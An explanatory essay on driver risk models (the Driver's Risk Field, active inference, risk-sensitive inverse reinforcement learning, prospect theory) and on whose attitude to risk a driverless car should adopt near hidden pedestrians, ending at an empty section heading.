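*Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) traces the subject back to the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks. In 1938, they proposed that drivers perceive a "field of safe travel", made up of the paths their car could take unimpeded. On the school street, this field runs down the middle of the road and narrows where a car door opens. The idea is qualitative, so it doesn't specify how fast to drive.

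In his theory of risk homeostasis (1982), Gerald Wilde proposed that each driver has a target level of risk, and slows down when the risk feels higher than the target and speeds up when it feels lower. If a council widens the road outside a school, the theory predicts that drivers will go faster until the risk feels the same as before.

Ray Fuller (2005) proposed that drivers hold the difficulty of the task constant, rather than the risk they feel. The two theories can predict different behavior beside a row of parked cars. Steering along a straight street is easy, so difficulty alone gives drivers little reason to slow down, but drivers who think about children hidden between the cars will feel the risk and may slow down.

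Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala (1976) had instead proposed that drivers react to perceived risk only when it passes a threshold, rather than regulating it continuously. In their model, perceived risk is the probability that a driver assigns to an event multiplied by its consequence. Below the threshold, any speed or position is acceptable to the driver.

Suppose a driver who likes to travel at 25 mph uses the school street in August, when there are no children or parked cars. In Wilde's theory, the driver would feel less risk than usual and speed up until the risk felt normal again. In Näätänen and Summala's theory, the driver would settle at 25 mph, because drivers don't correct for low risk.

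Kolekar and colleagues prefer the threshold because real drivers drift within their lane. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, or accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Kolekar and colleagues say a driver who held risk at a fixed level would have to follow a fixed path, such as the centre line. This seems too strong, since a driver could keep the same total risk by moving slightly off centre and slowing down a little. Still, the drifting does count against any theory in which drivers constantly minimise risk.

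*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) applies satisficing to two drivers whose cars are about to merge. Each simulated driver has a plan for the next 4 seconds and a set of probabilities for where the other car will be. The driver keeps to the plan until the estimated risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for a new plan close to the old one, such as braking slightly harder. The driver considers a different strategy only if that fails.

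A driver with a low threshold therefore gives way early, and one with a high threshold keeps going and benefits from the other's caution. Siebinga and colleagues ran this on a simplified track to show that it works, and left a detailed comparison with human driving for later.

### Time to collision and time headway

Drivers also have simpler cues, which don't require any probabilities. For a car travelling at speed $v_r$ at a distance $D$ behind another travelling at $v_f$, the two most common are

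$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{D}{v_r - v_f}, \qquad \text{time headway} = \frac{D}{v_r}.$$

If a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) is 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 30/(15 − 10) = 6 seconds and the time headway is 30/15 = 2 seconds. Time to collision assumes that neither car changes speed. Time headway is the time available for the driver to match the braking of the car in front if it brakes suddenly.

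Time to collision and headway can each indicate a risk that the other doesn't. If one car follows another at a distance of 5 metres and both travel at 15 m/s, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But the headway is a third of a second, which is less than most people need to react.

A driver can perceive time to collision without knowing any speed or distance. A car of width $W$ at distance $D$ ahead takes up an angle of about $\varphi = W/D$ in the driver's view. If the driver is moving at speed $v_r$ and the car ahead at a lower speed $v_f$, the angle grows at the rate $\dot\varphi = W(v_r - v_f)/D^2$. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives $D/(v_r - v_f)$, which is the time to collision.

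This growth of the image, called looming, is a weaker warning at longer distances. At 30 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide that is getting closer at 5 m/s grows in the driver's view by about 0.01 radians per second. At 90 metres, the rate is one ninth of that. People cannot perceive looming below a certain rate, so a driver may not notice at first that a distant car has started to brake.

Studies cited by Kolekar and colleagues found that drivers keep a nearly constant headway when the car in front is travelling faster than about 10 m/s. Drivers could do this by following a headway rule or by limiting their perceived risk. Siebinga and colleagues' simulated driver kept a human-like gap although it had no rule about time or distance and only limited its perceived risk.

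Neither cue helps while a child is hidden behind a parked car, because the driver has to see the child to judge the gap or notice looming.

### The Driver's Risk Field

Kolekar and colleagues turned the threshold theory into equations. They began with their earlier experiment, in which people in a driving simulator steered around obstacles and rated the risk. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) describes the set-up as 77 obstacles spread over the area in front of the car. The ratings and steering showed how much an obstacle at each position mattered to the driver. Kolekar and colleagues call this the Driver's Risk Field, and in their 2020 model it changes with speed and steering.

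The calculation starts with the path the car will follow if the driver holds the steering still. This path is a circular arc of radius $R = L/\tan\delta$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\delta$ is the steering angle.

The model then assigns a height to each point along the arc, representing how strongly the driver believes the car could soon be there. At a distance $s$ ahead, the height is

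$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{la})^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_{la}$ is how far ahead the driver looks in seconds, and $p$ sets the scale. The fitted values are $p$ = 0.0064 and $t_{la}$ = 3.5 seconds. At 10 m/s the field ends 35 metres ahead, and at 15 m/s it ends 52.5 metres ahead. A point 20 metres ahead has a height of 1.44 at the lower speed and 6.76 at the higher one.

To either side of the arc, the height falls off in a bell curve. Its width is

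$$\sigma_i = (m + k_i|\delta|)\,s + c,$$

with separate values of $k_i$ for the inside and outside of a bend. The constant $c$ is a quarter of the car's width, or 0.5 metres. The fitted $m$ is only 0.001, so on a straight road the field hardly widens with distance. In a bend it widens a lot on the outside, where $k$ is 1.38, and no more than on a straight road on the inside, where $k$ is zero. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles on a bend of 100-metre radius, the outer width 20 metres ahead is about 1.3 metres, compared with 0.52 on the inside. This reflects the fact that people steer less precisely the more they turn the wheel. It also makes the model cut corners, as drivers do.

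The last part is a map of costs. The driver's own lane costs nothing, the area beyond its edges costs 500 and a parked car costs 2,500, in arbitrary units. The model divides the scene into a grid, multiplies the height of the field at each grid point by the cost there, and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_{x,y} z(x,y)\,\text{cost}(x,y).$$

Here $z$ is the height of the field. The heights aren't true probabilities, because they don't add up to one. On a straight road, their total grows roughly with the cube of the speed.

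A simple controller compares $C$ with the driver's threshold. If $C$ is lower, the car accelerates or slows towards the driver's preferred speed. If $C$ is higher and the car is below that speed, the controller looks for a steering angle that would bring $C$ under the threshold. If it finds one, the car steers just enough and keeps accelerating. The car slows down only when steering isn't enough or it is already above the preferred speed.

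### Narrow lanes and parked cars

The model slows down on narrow roads, without a specific rule for doing so, because more of the field falls outside the lane. If the field's width parameter is 0.5 metres and the car is in the middle of a 3-metre lane, about 0.27% of the field lies beyond the lane's edges. In a 2.5-metre lane, about 1.24% does, which is 4.6 times as much.

Steering can't help, because moving away from one edge brings the car closer to the other. Suppose the total was exactly at the driver's threshold at 15 m/s in the wider lane. Since the total grows with the cube of the speed, the car has to slow to about 9 m/s (20 mph) in the narrower lane to bring it back to the threshold.

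The model treats parked cars in a similar way. At 15 m/s, a point on a parked car 20 metres ahead adds about 264 to the sum if the moving car will pass half a metre from it. Slowing to 10 m/s reduces that to about 56, while staying at 15 m/s and passing another half a metre away reduces it to about 10. When cars are parked on only one side, the modelled car therefore moves over and keeps most of its speed. When they are parked on both sides, it can't move away from one row without getting closer to the other, so it slows down.

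This only partly explains caution near schools. The model slows because it might hit the parked cars, but its cost map doesn't include a child behind them. With a metre of clearance, the parked cars add almost nothing to the sum, so the model could pass at close to its preferred speed. But if a child may run out at 3 m/s, no speed is safe for a car passing that close.

Kolekar and colleagues report a similar problem at junctions, where their model speeds up because the road is wider. They note that a person would do the opposite, and suggest adding "tactical costs" to places such as junctions and crossings. A designer could also add them to the gaps between parked cars, but the model was meant to avoid special rules of that kind.

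### One volunteer and seven scenarios

To find realistic settings, Kolekar and colleagues had a 25-year-old man drive a test track in a simulator ten times normally and ten times with the instruction to go faster. They fitted the shape of the field to his normal drives and kept it for the fast ones, changing only the settings that turn risk into action. The threshold rose from 3,000 to 5,200 and the preferred speed from 21.6 to 26 m/s (48 to 58 mph), and the car accelerated more readily. The model's speed and position mostly stayed within two standard deviations of the volunteer's.

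They then compared the model with published studies of other drivers in seven scenarios.

| Scenario | What drivers did in published studies | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Drove faster and cut corners less in gentler bends | The same |
| Lane width | Drove faster and drifted more in wider lanes | The same |
| Car parked partly in the lane | Slowed down and moved away from parked cars | The same |
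| Hazards beside the road | Moved away from the worse side, and drove slower with hazards on both | The same |
| Following a car | Kept a nearly constant headway, and braked harder when approaching faster | The same, but with a longer headway than average |
| Overtaking | Needed more distance to pass a faster car | The same, but didn't return fully to its lane |
| Oncoming traffic | Moved away, with mixed evidence on slowing | Moved away and slowed down |

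The results show that a single rule with a single set of costs can produce the right direction of change in many situations, whereas earlier models usually handled only one. However, Kolekar and colleagues compared trends, not the size of each effect, and they partly built some of those trends into the model. For example, they made the field lopsided in bends to allow for corner-cutting. They also chose which studies to compare, and no single study covered all their scenarios.

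A matching trend doesn't show that people slow down for the same reason as the model. Drivers in the studies may have slowed beside parked cars because they worried about pedestrians. The hazards in the roadside study were water and grass, whereas those in the model were rows of cars.

The results also don't rule out Wilde's target. Kolekar and colleagues mention an experiment in which drivers went faster when their car helped them stay in lane. In their model, such help would narrow the field, so the driver could go faster before reaching the threshold. Wilde's theory also predicts this. The model and the theory differ only when risk is below the threshold, where the simulated driver stops accelerating at a preferred speed.

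In a rival model, drivers always prefer less risk. Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, assume that the probability of a driver choosing an action falls exponentially with the resulting risk and the effort required. They fitted the model to data from six students, who drove a simulated road at night, steering around tyres with only their weaker hand. The model predicted the car's position 20 seconds ahead to within a few metres, but was less accurate about when the students sped up or slowed down. The researchers had told the students to stay close to 45 mph, so the test gives better evidence about how drivers steer than about how they adjust their speed to limit risk.

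### Simple rules and unreliable judgement

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that simple rules can do better than calculation in the cases Knight described where nobody knows the odds. For example, a fielder who runs so that the angle of their gaze to a high ball stays constant will arrive where it lands without calculating its path. A more complex method has to estimate many quantities from limited data, and errors in those estimates can do more harm than leaving the quantities out.

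Children may run out from behind parked cars so rarely that a planner's recordings contain no examples. A planner that relied only on those recordings would estimate the risk as zero and keep the car at 20 mph. A rule to pass parked cars outside schools at 10 mph would slow the car regardless of what the recordings contained.

But a simple rule needs a cutoff, and in Santa Monica a rule based on the 15 mph zone would have stopped applying just before the collision. The rule also causes the same delay when every parked car is plainly empty and the driver can see under and between them.

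A person's rule also works well only if they perceive accurately. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* (Ju and Wallraven, 2023), 78 students watched seven videos of cars on the Nürburgring race track in Germany. They used a joystick to continuously rate the risk on a first viewing and the speed on a second.

The car in one video averaged 139 km/h, the third slowest of the seven, but 35 students chose it as the fastest. Only 27 chose the car that was actually fastest, at 161 km/h. The slower car overtook six others, more than any other car in the set. The students tended to overestimate speed when the car overtook on a bend and underestimate it when the car in front pulled away on a straight.

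Students also rated risk and speed highest at different moments. In all seven videos, the moment they rated riskiest was on a bend, with another car ahead and getting closer, while the moments they rated fastest were all on straights. This isn't an error in itself, because it is reasonable to treat a bend as risky at a lower speed.

The students watched videos of a race with no visible speedometer, and they could not feel or control the car. They rated speed on a relative scale, so the ratings don't show how far off anyone was in km/h. Other studies that Ju and Wallraven cite point to errors in ordinary driving. People who have just left a motorway tend to underestimate their speed on urban roads, and distraction has the same effect. Young drivers who see little risk tend to underestimate hazards and overestimate their own skill.

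These errors matter more for some rules than others. A driver who works out a 2-second headway from speed and distance but underestimates the speed by 20% will leave only 1.6 seconds. If the driver instead counts the seconds after the car in front passes a lamp post, the error has no effect, because the method doesn't use speed.

People's mistakes in judging speed and distance are a reason for a driverless car to keep their rules, such as headway or time to collision, but apply them using its own sensors, which can measure its speed and the gap ahead much better than a person can. The sensors give it no such advantage when a child is hidden from view. In that case, the useful part of human judgement is the background knowledge that makes a driver expect a child.

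### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

People slow down when they can see less. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments by John Senders and colleagues, in which people drove wearing a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. Drivers went slower when the experimenters blocked the view for longer. In trials where the drivers controlled the visor, they looked more often when the experimenters set a higher speed. Senders and colleagues explained both results by supposing that uncertainty builds up while the view is blocked and that drivers try to limit it.

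Engström and colleagues reproduce this kind of behaviour with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that people act to bring about what they expect and prefer to observe, and to reduce their uncertainty. A simulated driver scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy and chooses the plan with the lowest score:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s,o\mid\pi)}\,D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big].$$

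$Q$ is what the driver believes about hidden facts $s$ and future observations $o$. $P(o)$ is high for observations the driver prefers. In this model the preferred speed is 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so driving at 8 m/s adds 2 units to the score at each step, and 6 m/s adds 8. A conflict with a pedestrian adds far more. The second term rewards plans whose observations would change the driver's beliefs, and $D_{KL}$ measures the size of that change.

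In the simulations, each driver approached a large parked vehicle. A driver who thought there was a 20% chance that a pedestrian would step out from behind it slowed down, saw that nobody was there and sped up again. A driver who was certain that nobody was there held 10 m/s. Engström and colleagues compare the second driver to a novice who hasn't yet learned how often people step out, or to someone who is drunk.

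The slowing came entirely from the first term, because the driver preferred to avoid both a conflict and hard braking. The second term had an effect when the driver could also move sideways. The driver then moved left for a better view, which resolved the uncertainty roughly one second earlier and allowed the car to speed up sooner. The driver who was certain drove straight on because there was nothing to learn.

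The reward for looking doesn't depend on how much harm is at stake, which is a weakness for a machine. If a look will settle a yes-or-no question, the reward is the entropy of the driver's belief, $-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of "yes". This is 0.50 when $q$ is 20% and 0.06 when $q$ is 1%. The reward is the same whether the question is about a child or a pigeon, so any difference between them has to come from the first term.

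No pedestrian was actually present in these simulations, so they show slowing but not whether it would have prevented a collision. They also used only two levels of belief, 20% and zero. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, varied the belief and put a pedestrian on the road. Some pedestrians rushed out, and others hesitated, stopped halfway or turned back. The table gives averages over 600 runs for each setting.

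| Car | Collisions | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 0% belief in a hidden pedestrian | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| Starts with 20% belief | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| Starts with 40% belief | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| Starts with 80% belief | 5.3% | 8.7 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near the parked vehicle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |

The car with 40% belief took the same time as the car with the fixed rule but had less than a third as many collisions. This is evidence against the particular speed in the rule, which the paper doesn't give. A slower speed might have done better. The car with the fixed rule also couldn't predict what the pedestrian would do.

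A starting belief of 80% also suited the test because there really was a pedestrian. On an ordinary street, hardly any parked vehicles hide someone about to step out, so a car with accurate beliefs would start with a much lower one, and this planner collided more often when its starting belief was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest another model could set the starting belief from the scene, for example by raising it when a bus has stopped at a crossing.

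While the view is blocked, their planner also stops lowering its estimate of the chance that a pedestrian is there. In one example without this step, the estimate gradually fell to zero because the car hadn't detected anyone, so the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. But this step also discards the evidence from seeing nobody run out.

To prepare for sudden movements, the planner adds predictions in which some pedestrians surge forward, reverse or freeze, much as Zhao and Soatto's planner adds dangerous predictions. Raising the share of these predictions from zero to 80% reduced the collision rate from 9.5% to 2.3%. The average minimum time to collision in successful runs also fell, from 1.74 to 0.96 seconds, probably because the more careful car got through some close encounters that would otherwise have ended in a crash and been left out of the average. A shorter time to collision can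 therefore wrongly suggest a loss of safety when researchers measure it only in runs without a crash.

Chen and colleagues call the behaviour human-like, but they didn't compare it with human driving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated drivers with human ones in sudden conflicts between vehicles. The simulated driver perceives other cars through looming, has a limited ability to plan under pressure, and takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

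The simulated driver accumulates surprise as events depart from what it expected and preferred, and replans completely only when the total passes a threshold. It starts by assuming that other drivers will follow the rules, because otherwise it would swerve away from harmless cars in the next lane. Once another car breaks a rule, the simulated driver considers that the car may do so again.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match people's responses to a car braking in front and to an oncoming car crossing into their lane. With the same settings, it also closely reproduced what people did in a third situation, where a car failed to give way at a junction. This is better evidence than matching trends, because the model wasn't fitted to behaviour in that third situation. But the test covers how people react once a conflict has begun, so it doesn't show whether they would have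 slowed down beforehand.

*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) presents another model, which assumes that drivers have limited attention and feel risk from an object only if it is about to enter a zone around their car. The zone gets longer at higher speeds but hardly any wider. Ignoring other objects saves effort, but a child beside the road and just outside the zone adds no perceived risk until the model predicts that she will enter it.

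Models of this kind can also help test driverless cars. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that popular simulators, including CARLA, usually move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths. A driver model that slows near a parked bus would give a driverless car more realistic traffic. It could also serve as a benchmark for the car's own caution, as Waymo's model of an attentive driver did after Santa Monica. But copying a person's threshold would also mean copying their willingness to take risks, and the only threshold fitted to the Driver's Risk Field came from one man in a simulator, where no child was at risk.

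## Whose attitude to risk a machine should have

Better sensors and more data can improve a car's estimates of what might happen on the street and how likely it is, but those estimates don't determine whose willingness to take risks the car should copy, if anyone's.

Two engineers can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a car should slow down for a row of parked cars outside a school. Suppose they agree that slowing adds 11 seconds to the trip and lowers the chance of hitting a child by one in a million. They also agree to count a second of delay as 1 unit of harm and hitting a child as 10 million. Slowing then adds 11 units of harm through delay and prevents 10 on average. A risk-neutral engineer, who considers only the average, would keep the car at its usual speed. A risk-averse engineer gives the small chance of disaster more weight than the average does, and might slow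 the car down.

The planner could use the attitude to risk of the passenger, the people on the pavement, the car's maker or a regulator. It could also use an average of many people's choices.

### Working out an attitude from behaviour

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning a person's attitude to risk from how they drive. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what a person does to the costs that would explain it, and usually assumes that people minimise average cost. The risk-sensitive version also infers the person's risk metric.

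The method needs a record of what the person did in each situation, a model of how the vehicle moves, a list of things that could happen next, and a list of features that might matter to the person, such as distance and smoothness. It doesn't need an estimate of how likely the person thinks each event is.

Majumdar and colleagues tested it on ten people playing a driving game. Each player used a joystick to follow a lead car as closely as possible without overtaking it. The lead car made a random move every 2 seconds, with a 65% chance of keeping its normal speed and a 2.5% chance of slowing by 7.5 m/s. The players knew the possible moves but not their probabilities, and a timer on the screen counted down to the next move.

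Just after the lead car moves, the player briefly has nothing to guess, so their reaction shows which outcomes they care about. Their behavior just before the lead car moves shows how they prepare for what it might do. The method first infers the costs from the reactions, then infers the risk metric from the preparations.

It represents that metric as a set of probability distributions and assumes that the player guards against the worst distribution in the set, as a distributionally robust planner does. Each choice the player makes shrinks the set.

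Suppose the ideal gap is zero if the lead car holds its speed and 30 metres if it brakes, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the actual and ideal gaps. A player who gave braking a probability $p$ and minimised the average penalty would keep a gap of $30p$ metres. A player who stays 24 metres back is therefore acting as if braking were 80% likely, and the method rules out lower probabilities. For a player who stays 6 metres back, the figure is 20%, and the method rules out higher probabilities.

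Using a set also allows for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, and so do people offered $10 for drawing a black one. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices. But if a person thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls and assumes the worst for each bet, a bet on either colour is worth $4 at that urn and $5 at the first.

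The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap more accurately than an average-cost model for eight of the ten players, by up to about 30%. For one of the others, its error was twice the average-cost model's, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it needed more data for that player. Because of that player, the two models' average errors across all ten differ by only about 2%. The method also can't restore a probability it has ruled out, so it would still rate a player as cautious even if they became less cautious halfway through.

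Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, repeated the test with a steering wheel, pedals and a realistic simulator. The lead car had a 30% chance of braking at each move. One player, who stayed about six car lengths back, acted as if the chance were between 50% and 85%. The risk-sensitive model predicted this player's gap about 22% better than the average-cost model. The risk-sensitive model did no better than the average-cost model for a player who followed closely and showed no sign of risk aversion.

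These results don't show why the cautious player stayed back. The player may have known that braking was fairly unlikely and given it extra weight because a crash would be bad. But nobody had told the players the odds, so this one may have overestimated them. The inferred set looks the same in both cases, so a car that copied the player could be repeating the player's misjudgment of the odds rather than adopting their attitude to risk.

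### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It replaces each outcome $R$ with a subjective value $v(R)$ and each probability $p$ with a weight $w(p)$:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

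Outcomes count as gains or losses from a starting point. Each extra dollar matters less as the amount grows when $a$ and $b$ are below 1. A loss matters more than a gain of the same size when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $c$ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The constant $c$ can differ between gains and losses.

Suppose a driver who is returning a rental car reaches a yellow light. Stopping means a $30 late fee. Driving on brings a 5% chance of a $500 fine, which averages $25, so driving on is cheaper on average. Take $b$ = 0.88 and $c$ = 0.69 as illustrative values. The 5% chance then gets a weight of 0.111. The fine has a subjective size of $500^{0.88}$, or 237, and the fee has one of 19.9. Driving on therefore counts as a loss of 0.111 × 237 = 26.4, which is worse than 19.9, so the driver stops. ($\lambda$ multiplies both losses and makes no difference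 here.)

With these values, the driver would pay up to about $41 to avoid an average loss of $25. If the chance of a fine were 95%, the driver would pay only up to about $416 to avoid an average loss of $475. The same person can therefore be risk-averse about an unlikely loss and risk-seeking about a likely one.

The theory's implications are less clear for the risk that a child is behind a parked car. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 72 in a million, which would make a driver very cautious. But some people ignore very unlikely events altogether, and a driver's choices about a 5% chance of a fine don't show whether that driver would overweight a one-in-a-million chance or ignore it.

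*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combines the two approaches, using a value function based on prospect theory to infer people's attitudes from their behaviour.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues used prospect theory to help robots predict what people will do. They compared it with the "noisily rational" model common in robotics, which assumes people usually choose the option with the best average result but sometimes err at random. The researchers explain on the Stanford AI Lab blog that no setting of that model makes an option with a worse average result the most likely choice.

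In their first study, 30 people online imagined reaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would bring a $500 fine, and returning the car late would bring a fee. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was better on average. The prospect-theory model matched these choices more closely than the noisily rational one. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the better option and the two models matched people's choices about equally well.

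In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Of 50 people online, 84% preferred the stable tower. Ten others worked with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot using the noisily rational model predicted that the person would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup the person wanted. A robot using the prospect-theory model got in the way less, and the pair finished sooner.

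The evidence that the prospect-theory model predicts choices better is weaker than it looks. Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored both models on the same choices they used to fit them, and the prospect-theory model has more adjustable settings. Their significance tests for accuracy also appear to treat 30 random draws of those settings, rather than people, as the sample. The "worse" tower was worse by only one point in 21.

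A third experiment is more convincing because the researchers fitted the models on one maze game and tested them on another. Seventeen people each played both games, and the prospect-theory model did better overall. Most players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, but most avoided a 5% chance of losing 8.4 points, even though taking that chance was better on average.

A robot that predicts someone's attitude to risk doesn't have to share it. Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn left across the path of a driver approaching a yellow light. If the car predicts that the driver will gamble on the light, it should wait, whereas adopting the driver's attitude would make it gamble on yellow lights itself. If it predicts that the driver will stop, it can turn sooner. Kwon and colleagues distinguish their approach from making a robot always act in a risk-averse way.

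### The argument for copying the user

The case for copying has to rest on a reason why the user's attitude should count. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, an article for the US National Academy of Engineering, argues that a system's attitude should match that of the person whose decision it is. Applied to a machine that acts for its user, the argument needs five premises:

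1. No attitude to risk is the right one for everybody.
2. Any rule for choosing between uncertain outcomes expresses some attitude, so the machine can't avoid having one.
3. A machine acting on someone's behalf should choose as that person would.
4. The machine can find out what that person's attitude is.
5. The person is the one who bears the risk.

Paté-Cornell gives a medical example that fits these premises. After an unclear scan and a negative biopsy, an AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient was less risk-averse than the system, knew her own medical history and had a second opinion, so she declined. She was still free of cancer 25 years later. Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right, but a good outcome doesn't show that a gamble was wise. A stronger reason to go by the patient's attitude to risk is that both the surgery and any cancer would have happened to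 her.

Some decision theorists think there is one right attitude to risk, because a rational person always maximises expected utility and so has no further aversion to risk. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report on risk alignment with funding from OpenAI, reply that real people rarely choose this way. But how people choose doesn't settle what is rational. The three also accept that some attitudes are unreasonable, such as that of a driver who goes 30 mph over the speed limit. So there must be limits on which attitudes a machine copies, even if many are acceptable.

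Whether a machine should take the same risks as its user depends on what the machine is for. Rethink Priorities distinguishes a proxy, which represents its user, from an off-the-shelf tool, which the user picks for its results. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name is a proxy, so it should take the risks that person would take. A driverless taxi seems closer to a tool, since passengers don't expect even a human taxi driver to drive as they would. Similarly, doctors don't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants.

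A supporter of copying can answer that people care about the risks taken as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has more money but may still feel wronged. A passenger whose taxi arrives early after several near misses could have the same complaint. This gives the taxi company a reason not to take more risk with passengers than they would accept, but not a reason to take as much risk as the boldest of them would like.

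### Finding out what people want

People's choices are often too inconsistent to reveal a single attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities reports that measured attitudes vary with the person, the context and the method of asking. Someone who always chooses the safe investment may also want to avoid being poor in retirement, which always investing safely makes harder.

A similar conflict can arise in a car whose passenger is very risk-averse about being late. If the car copied this attitude, it might speed to have the best chance of arriving on time, and so endanger people on the street. The planner has to identify what the passenger is cautious about before copying that caution.

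Asking users for feedback could help a system learn their attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities suggests that after a bad result, the system could tell its user that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This would work for restaurant bookings but not for a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child, because most users who accept that risk will never see the outcome.

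Averaging many people's choices would smooth out individual inconsistencies, but the average may not represent anyone. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's experiments with gambles, 56–81% of people were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% sought risk. How people drive can also differ from how they want to drive. Rethink Priorities notes that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and that cautious drivers have to keep up because going much slower is dangerous. A car that learned from their speeds would wrongly infer that they were willing to take risks.

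### When other people bear the risk

Even when a passenger has a clear and consistent attitude to risk, other people could be hurt too. Paté-Cornell says that whoever rides in an autonomous vehicle takes on its inherent risk, and that designers should account for the attitudes of expected customers. She imagines a knob that lets passengers set their own level of risk aversion, but expects liability problems if the car crashes while the knob is at a risky setting. The knob also raises a moral problem, because the girl in Santa Monica would have had no access to it. Paté-Cornell allows for society as a kind of "mega decision-maker", but her article concentrates on individuals.

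The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when we decide on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume they are as risk-averse as a reasonable person could be. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but does not need permission to repair them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have left on time.

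Rethink Priorities objects that this counts losses but ignores missed gains. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious loses the chance of a higher return, and has grounds to complain. Assuming that losses matter more is already a risk-averse position.

The objection works for an investor because the same person bears the losses and receives the gains. On the school street, only the passenger benefits from the 11 seconds saved, so the child gives up nothing if the car is cautious. I think this makes Buchak's rule more convincing for people outside the car than for passengers. But the rule depends heavily on the word "reasonable". The most cautious pedestrian might want the car to stay parked, and someone has to decide whether that attitude is reasonable.

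### One attitude in thousands of cars

A risk that a single driver could ignore becomes a regular event across a fleet. Suppose passing a row of parked cars without slowing adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child. A parent who does this twice every school day would hit a child about once in 2,600 years. A company's 3,000 cars, each passing ten such rows a day for 190 school days a year, would make 5.7 million passes and hit about six extra children a year.

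Human drivers who made the same number of passes in the same way would hit just as many, so the fleet isn't more dangerous in itself. But the company, unlike any individual parent, can foresee the total and change it with one software update.

The company would also save its passengers about 17,400 hours a year by not slowing. On the two engineers' scale, this is still slightly better on average than avoiding the six collisions. Anyone who finds that exchange unacceptable has reason to think 10 million was too low a figure for hitting a child. So the fleet objection is about how bad an injury is as well as about attitudes to risk.

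Fleets should arguably be *less* risk-averse than individuals. Rethink Priorities describes a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. The average gain is $125 a toss (Rethink Priorities gives $250), and the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% with one toss to about 7% with 100. A company that handles millions of trips could likewise disregard how much small losses, such as delays and scratched bumpers, vary from trip to trip.

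That reasoning assumes that the same party takes the wins and the losses, but a child hit by one car gains nothing from the other cars' safe trips. It also assumes that the tosses are independent, whereas cars running the same software share its errors. If the true risk is ten in a million, it is that high for every car, and the fleet hits nearly 60 extra children a year. The company therefore has more reason than a single driver to guard against such an error.

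Having each car copy its passenger's attitude to risk would at least prevent one company's attitude from spreading to every car. Rethink Priorities worries that a few AI models could make decisions that millions of people used to make for themselves. But cars that copied different passengers would still use the same predictions, and a pedestrian would face a different level of risk from each car.

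### Limits set by makers and regulators

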